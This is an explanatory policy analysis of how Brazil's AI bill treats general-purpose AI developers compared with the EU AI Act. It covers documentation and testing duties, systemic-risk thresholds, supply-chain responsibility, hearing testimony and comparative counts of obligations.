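Wagner Meira Júnior doubted that rules written for a fixed product could work for AI. He told the July hearing that systems now have at least one new version a day and that their users change too. He understood Article 32 of the June text as requiring a ten-year guarantee, and asked which version a developer was supposed to guarantee. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro described the same provision as a requirement to keep documentation for ten years, which would be much easier to meet. In the December text, Article 32 has no ten-year period. Developers that supply a model for others to build on must cooperate with them for as long as they provide and support the service.

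Meira's broader point still applies to the legal tool. If the foreign company updates its model, the tool may behave differently even though neither the Brazilian company nor the court has changed it. The court's test records would then describe a version that no longer exists. The December text requires a new impact assessment at least when a system changes significantly, and anyone in the chain who discovers an unexpected and relevant risk must tell the others immediately. This avoids daily reassessments, which Meira feared would cost more than running the system. But someone still has to decide whether an update is significant, and probably only the foreign company will know what changed.

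Neumann asked the senators to consider Brazil's reliance on other people's models when discussing responsibility. He also expected rigorous, continuous testing to be especially costly for general-purpose AI because it has so many possible uses. A company that fine-tunes an imported model can test its own product but cannot document training data it has never seen.

The December text lets companies request the information they need from others in the chain, subject to trade secrets. This could work when a foreign supplier sells access through an API, since the supplier has a contract, a paying customer and a legal duty to cooperate. It would probably help much less with downloaded open-source models, which Neumann says most Brazilian companies use. The duty to cooperate lasts only as long as the original developer provides service or support, and the developer may provide neither. The Brazilian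 company would then have to rely on whatever documentation came with the model.

Thiago Sombra had suggested a partial remedy to the senators in October 2023, citing the American law professor Frank Pasquale's work on watermarks and labels along the chain of AI developers. The labels would show where one company's part ends and the next one's begins, and so help set limits on liability. For the legal tool, they might identify who trained the base model, who fine-tuned it and which version they fine-tuned.

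Article 19 of the December text requires an identifier in synthetic content, including text, so that people can check its authenticity or origin. A contract drafted with the tool might therefore carry a mark showing that AI generated it, though regulators still have to settle the details. Article 19 does not require the mark to show which company in the chain caused an error in the contract.

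## How did the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI shape the Brazilian debate?

The EU AI Act influenced Brazil's rules for general-purpose AI in two stages. The Senate's June 2024 text closely resembles an early European draft, and the December 2024 text added the idea of systemic risk, which is central to the final Act. By then, the rapporteur was also presenting the bill as a departure from the European approach. Maranhão hardly took part in that argument. His criticism of the bill was broader, and much of it would also apply to the EU Act.

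### What Brazil could have borrowed, and when

| Date | European Union | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act, without special rules for general-purpose AI | |
| December 2022 | Governments agree a position that includes general-purpose systems | Commission of Jurists delivers its draft |
| May–June 2023 | Parliament adopts a position with duties for foundation models | Pacheco introduces PL 2338 |
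| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | Senator Pontes proposes a weaker text |
| March–June 2024 | Parliament and governments approve the Act | Gomes presents his June text |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| November–December 2024 | | Gomes adds systemic risk; Senate approves the bill |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Chamber committee holds hearings |
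| August 2026 | Commission gains enforcement powers over these models | Bill still awaits a Chamber vote |

The jurists could draw on the Commission's 2021 proposal, but it had no rules for foundation models. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira (2023) acknowledged that the Brazilian bill mirrored the EU's in many respects, including its risk levels and list of high-risk uses, but they rejected the term "legal transplant" because the Brazilian bill also gave individuals enforceable rights. They hoped that Gomes would add rules for generative AI.

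Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, listed the regulation of general-purpose AI among the changes that would align the bill with the "international context". He named no foreign law in that passage, but the wording suggests that he drew on the position the European Parliament had adopted in June 2023. Article 28b of that position dealt with foundation models, and Article 32 of Gomes's text follows it almost point by point. Both articles require developers to show through testing that they have reduced foreseeable risks, and both list performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity in that order. Both also include the ten-year record-keeping rule that Wagner Meira Júnior questioned at the July hearing.

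European negotiators had replaced Article 28b in their agreement of December 2023, six months before Gomes presented his text. He had access to the final rules but seems to have based developers' duties on the older ones.

The bill's definition of AI came largely from ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. In May 2024, ANPD (2024) objected that the committee's draft definition left out the generation of content, unlike the EU Act's definition and the updated one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. ANPD proposed new wording, which Gomes adopted almost unchanged in June.

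The final Act probably did influence the next version of the bill. In *Complementação de Voto*, his supplementary report of late 2024, Gomes introduced systemic risk as a condition for additional duties on general-purpose AI. He also wrote that the new text moved away from Europe's precautionary approach, and cited criticism of that approach by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. Using the European condition was compatible with that move because it let him apply the extra duties to fewer developers.

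In March 2024, the month the European Parliament approved the Act, a delegation that included Brazilian senators met US officials and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington. Martins (2025), in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, reported that two of the senators later submitted dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some with identical wording.

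### What the EU requires of model developers

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024, as Barbieri Advogados notes, but its duties apply in stages. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

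Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

A model falls in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users.

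A modest national model would fall far below the threshold. For example, a Portuguese-language model might have 7 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and be trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. It might also fall outside the basic duties, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

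These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would not change the two sets of model duties or the computing threshold.

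### Where the Senate's text differs

The EU regulates the model separately from the products companies build with it. The Brazilian texts are less consistent. In June 2024, Gomes defined a general-purpose "system" but placed the duties on the developer of a general-purpose "model". His definition seems to merge the final EU Act's separate definitions of models and systems. The December text defines systemic risk in terms of systems but requires the developer to describe the model. The difference matters when one company supplies the model and another sells the product, though a company that sells both under one name may not notice it.

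Brazil's trigger for stricter duties is also much less precise than the EU's, because the developer judges systemic risk in its own assessment, without a computing threshold. A threshold written into law can become outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. But a regulator can more easily check how much computing power a developer used than whether it judged its own model correctly. The developer of the small Portuguese model would have to make this assessment in Brazil but might have no duties as a model provider in the EU.

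In late 2024, Gomes also removed a criterion about scale from the bill's general risk rules. His June text had let regulators consider large-scale deployment, including the number of people affected, when they added high-risk uses. He dropped the criterion because most AI systems train on large volumes of data, but how much data a system learns from is different from how many people it affects. A small model can affect millions of people if a government uses it to decide who receives benefits.

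The EU also applies some duties more widely than the Senate's text does. In the EU, all providers must publish a summary of their training content, and most must give information to companies that build on their models. The Senate's text applies its versions of these duties only to models that pose systemic risk, although a separate article makes every developer disclose the copyrighted works it used. A Brazilian company that builds on a commercial model that doesn't pose systemic risk would therefore have to rely on its general right to request information from its supplier.

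In other respects, the Brazilian duties are stricter. Developers would have to design models with systemic risk to use less energy. The European Parliament proposed this in 2023, but the final EU Act only requires providers to document energy consumption. Brazil would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders for using their works in training, which the EU Act does not. Martins considers this payment rule perhaps the bill's most distinctive feature.

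The EU AI Act and the Brazilian bill both place the special duties for general-purpose AI on the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. A company that fine-tunes a large model on Brazilian legal documents would almost never reach that level. The Senate's text, by contrast, uses only the test of "substantial modification", which it doesn't define. The European rule would probably be clearer and lighter for the Brazilian companies that Maranhão wanted to see in the middle of the supply chain.

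### Does Brazil's bill impose more obligations?

ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024) lists 56 obligations in the November 2024 draft, against 39 in the EU Act. The Brazilian obligations also applied more broadly, with 33 of the 56 covering developers, distributors and deployers. In the EU Act, 38 of the 39 applied to developers and only 12 to distributors. About a third of the European obligations had a Brazilian equivalent.

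ITS Rio repeated the comparison for the text now in the Chamber. Its *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) lists 68 Brazilian obligations and 43 European ones. Half of the Brazilian obligations apply to all three kinds of company.

These totals are only a rough guide, and ITS Rio describes the work as exploratory. The EU's total rose from 39 to 43 although the Act had not been amended, so the count depends heavily on how the researchers divided up the articles. The 2024 list includes energy efficiency twice, as well as the criteria regulators use to classify systems, which are not duties for companies. The 2025 list includes the preliminary assessment as a general duty, although it is now optional for most companies, and the state's duty to promote the Portuguese language.

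The finding about who has the obligations is more useful, but it does not apply to general-purpose AI. The 2025 list has nine duties for general-purpose AI, all of which fall on the developer alone, much as in the EU. Brazil distributes duties more widely mainly through its rules on affected people's rights, high-risk systems and the public sector. A Brazilian company that only applies a foreign model would still have to comply with many of those rules.

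### Should Brazil follow a foreign model?

Witnesses at the July 2024 hearing disagreed about how much Brazil should learn from abroad, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis wanted the bill to follow international best practice and harmonise with foreign rules. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil wanted Brazil to look to countries that effectively protect their citizens' rights. Artur Romeu thought the EU could learn from Brazil, because the bill protected the integrity of information. But according to Martins, senators removed most references to information integrity before the final vote, after pressure from technology companies and opposition members.

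Brazil's treatment of social media shows why copying only part of the EU's approach can be risky. Mendes and Kira explained that the EU had left social media recommendation systems off its high-risk list because another law, the Digital Services Act, covered their systemic risks. Brazil's Senate dropped these systems from its own list in December 2024, even though Brazil had no comparable law and its platform bill had stalled.

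In July 2025, Bioni and colleagues argued that Brazil need not copy either the EU or Texas. They described the EU AI Act as a prescriptive text of more than 200 pages that could quickly become obsolete, and preferred Brazil's plan to rely on existing sector regulators, coordinated by the ANPD. They used Texas as an example of deregulation to attract technology companies, and saw the same approach in a law passed by the Brazilian state of Goiás. That law emphasises the rights of AI developers and operators and has two chapters on attracting data centres. They feared that a similar national law would leave Brazil exporting data and natural resources while importing AI systems unsuited to the country.

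Bioni and Mendes had helped write the original bill, so they were partly defending their own work. They said the bill was in no way a copy of the EU Act. The bill as a whole is not a copy, but their claim is too strong for the section on general-purpose AI. They also presented Brazil's approach as regulation after the fact, although developers would have to meet the bill's requirements before putting models with systemic risk on the market.

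Bioni and colleagues' main example of regulation and innovation working together was Pix, Brazil's popular instant payment system. Pix shows what a public body can achieve, but the central bank built and runs it as well as regulating it, so it supports Maranhão's case for public investment at least as well as it supports the case for regulation. Bioni and colleagues also asked the Chamber to add shared data for training AI and support for research on open systems, both of which Maranhão would probably welcome.

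Maranhão's own view of the European rules is harder to establish. His October 2023 remark about every country adapting its laws was general, and he did not mention the EU Act in the surviving parts of his July 2024 testimony or in his slides for the Senate seminar that year.

The slides do show why he might be wary of it. Maranhão began with three "vices" that he thought lawyers had inherited from the modern state. These were the assumptions that rules become binding through state intervention, through imposed expectations about conduct, and for the sake of individual rights. He questioned all three, and listed international contracts, certification schemes, international organisations and the terms of use of digital platforms as other sources of binding rules. He then asked how Brazil planned to enter the AI market and how it could get companies to commit to responsible risk management.

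The EU Act largely fits the "traditional model" that Maranhão saw in PL 2338, since it also relies on compulsory rules and fines. But providers of general-purpose models can choose to sign a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and others, and use it to show that they comply with the Act. This is fairly close to the certification he proposed, except that the legal duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

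His alternative sources of rules have a drawback for a country that imports most of its models. A Brazilian company that builds on a foreign model already has to accept the supplier's terms of use and usually has little power to negotiate them. If Brazil relied mainly on private rules, foreign companies would write many of them, and the country could have less say over its AI market than if Congress had copied the EU AI Act.
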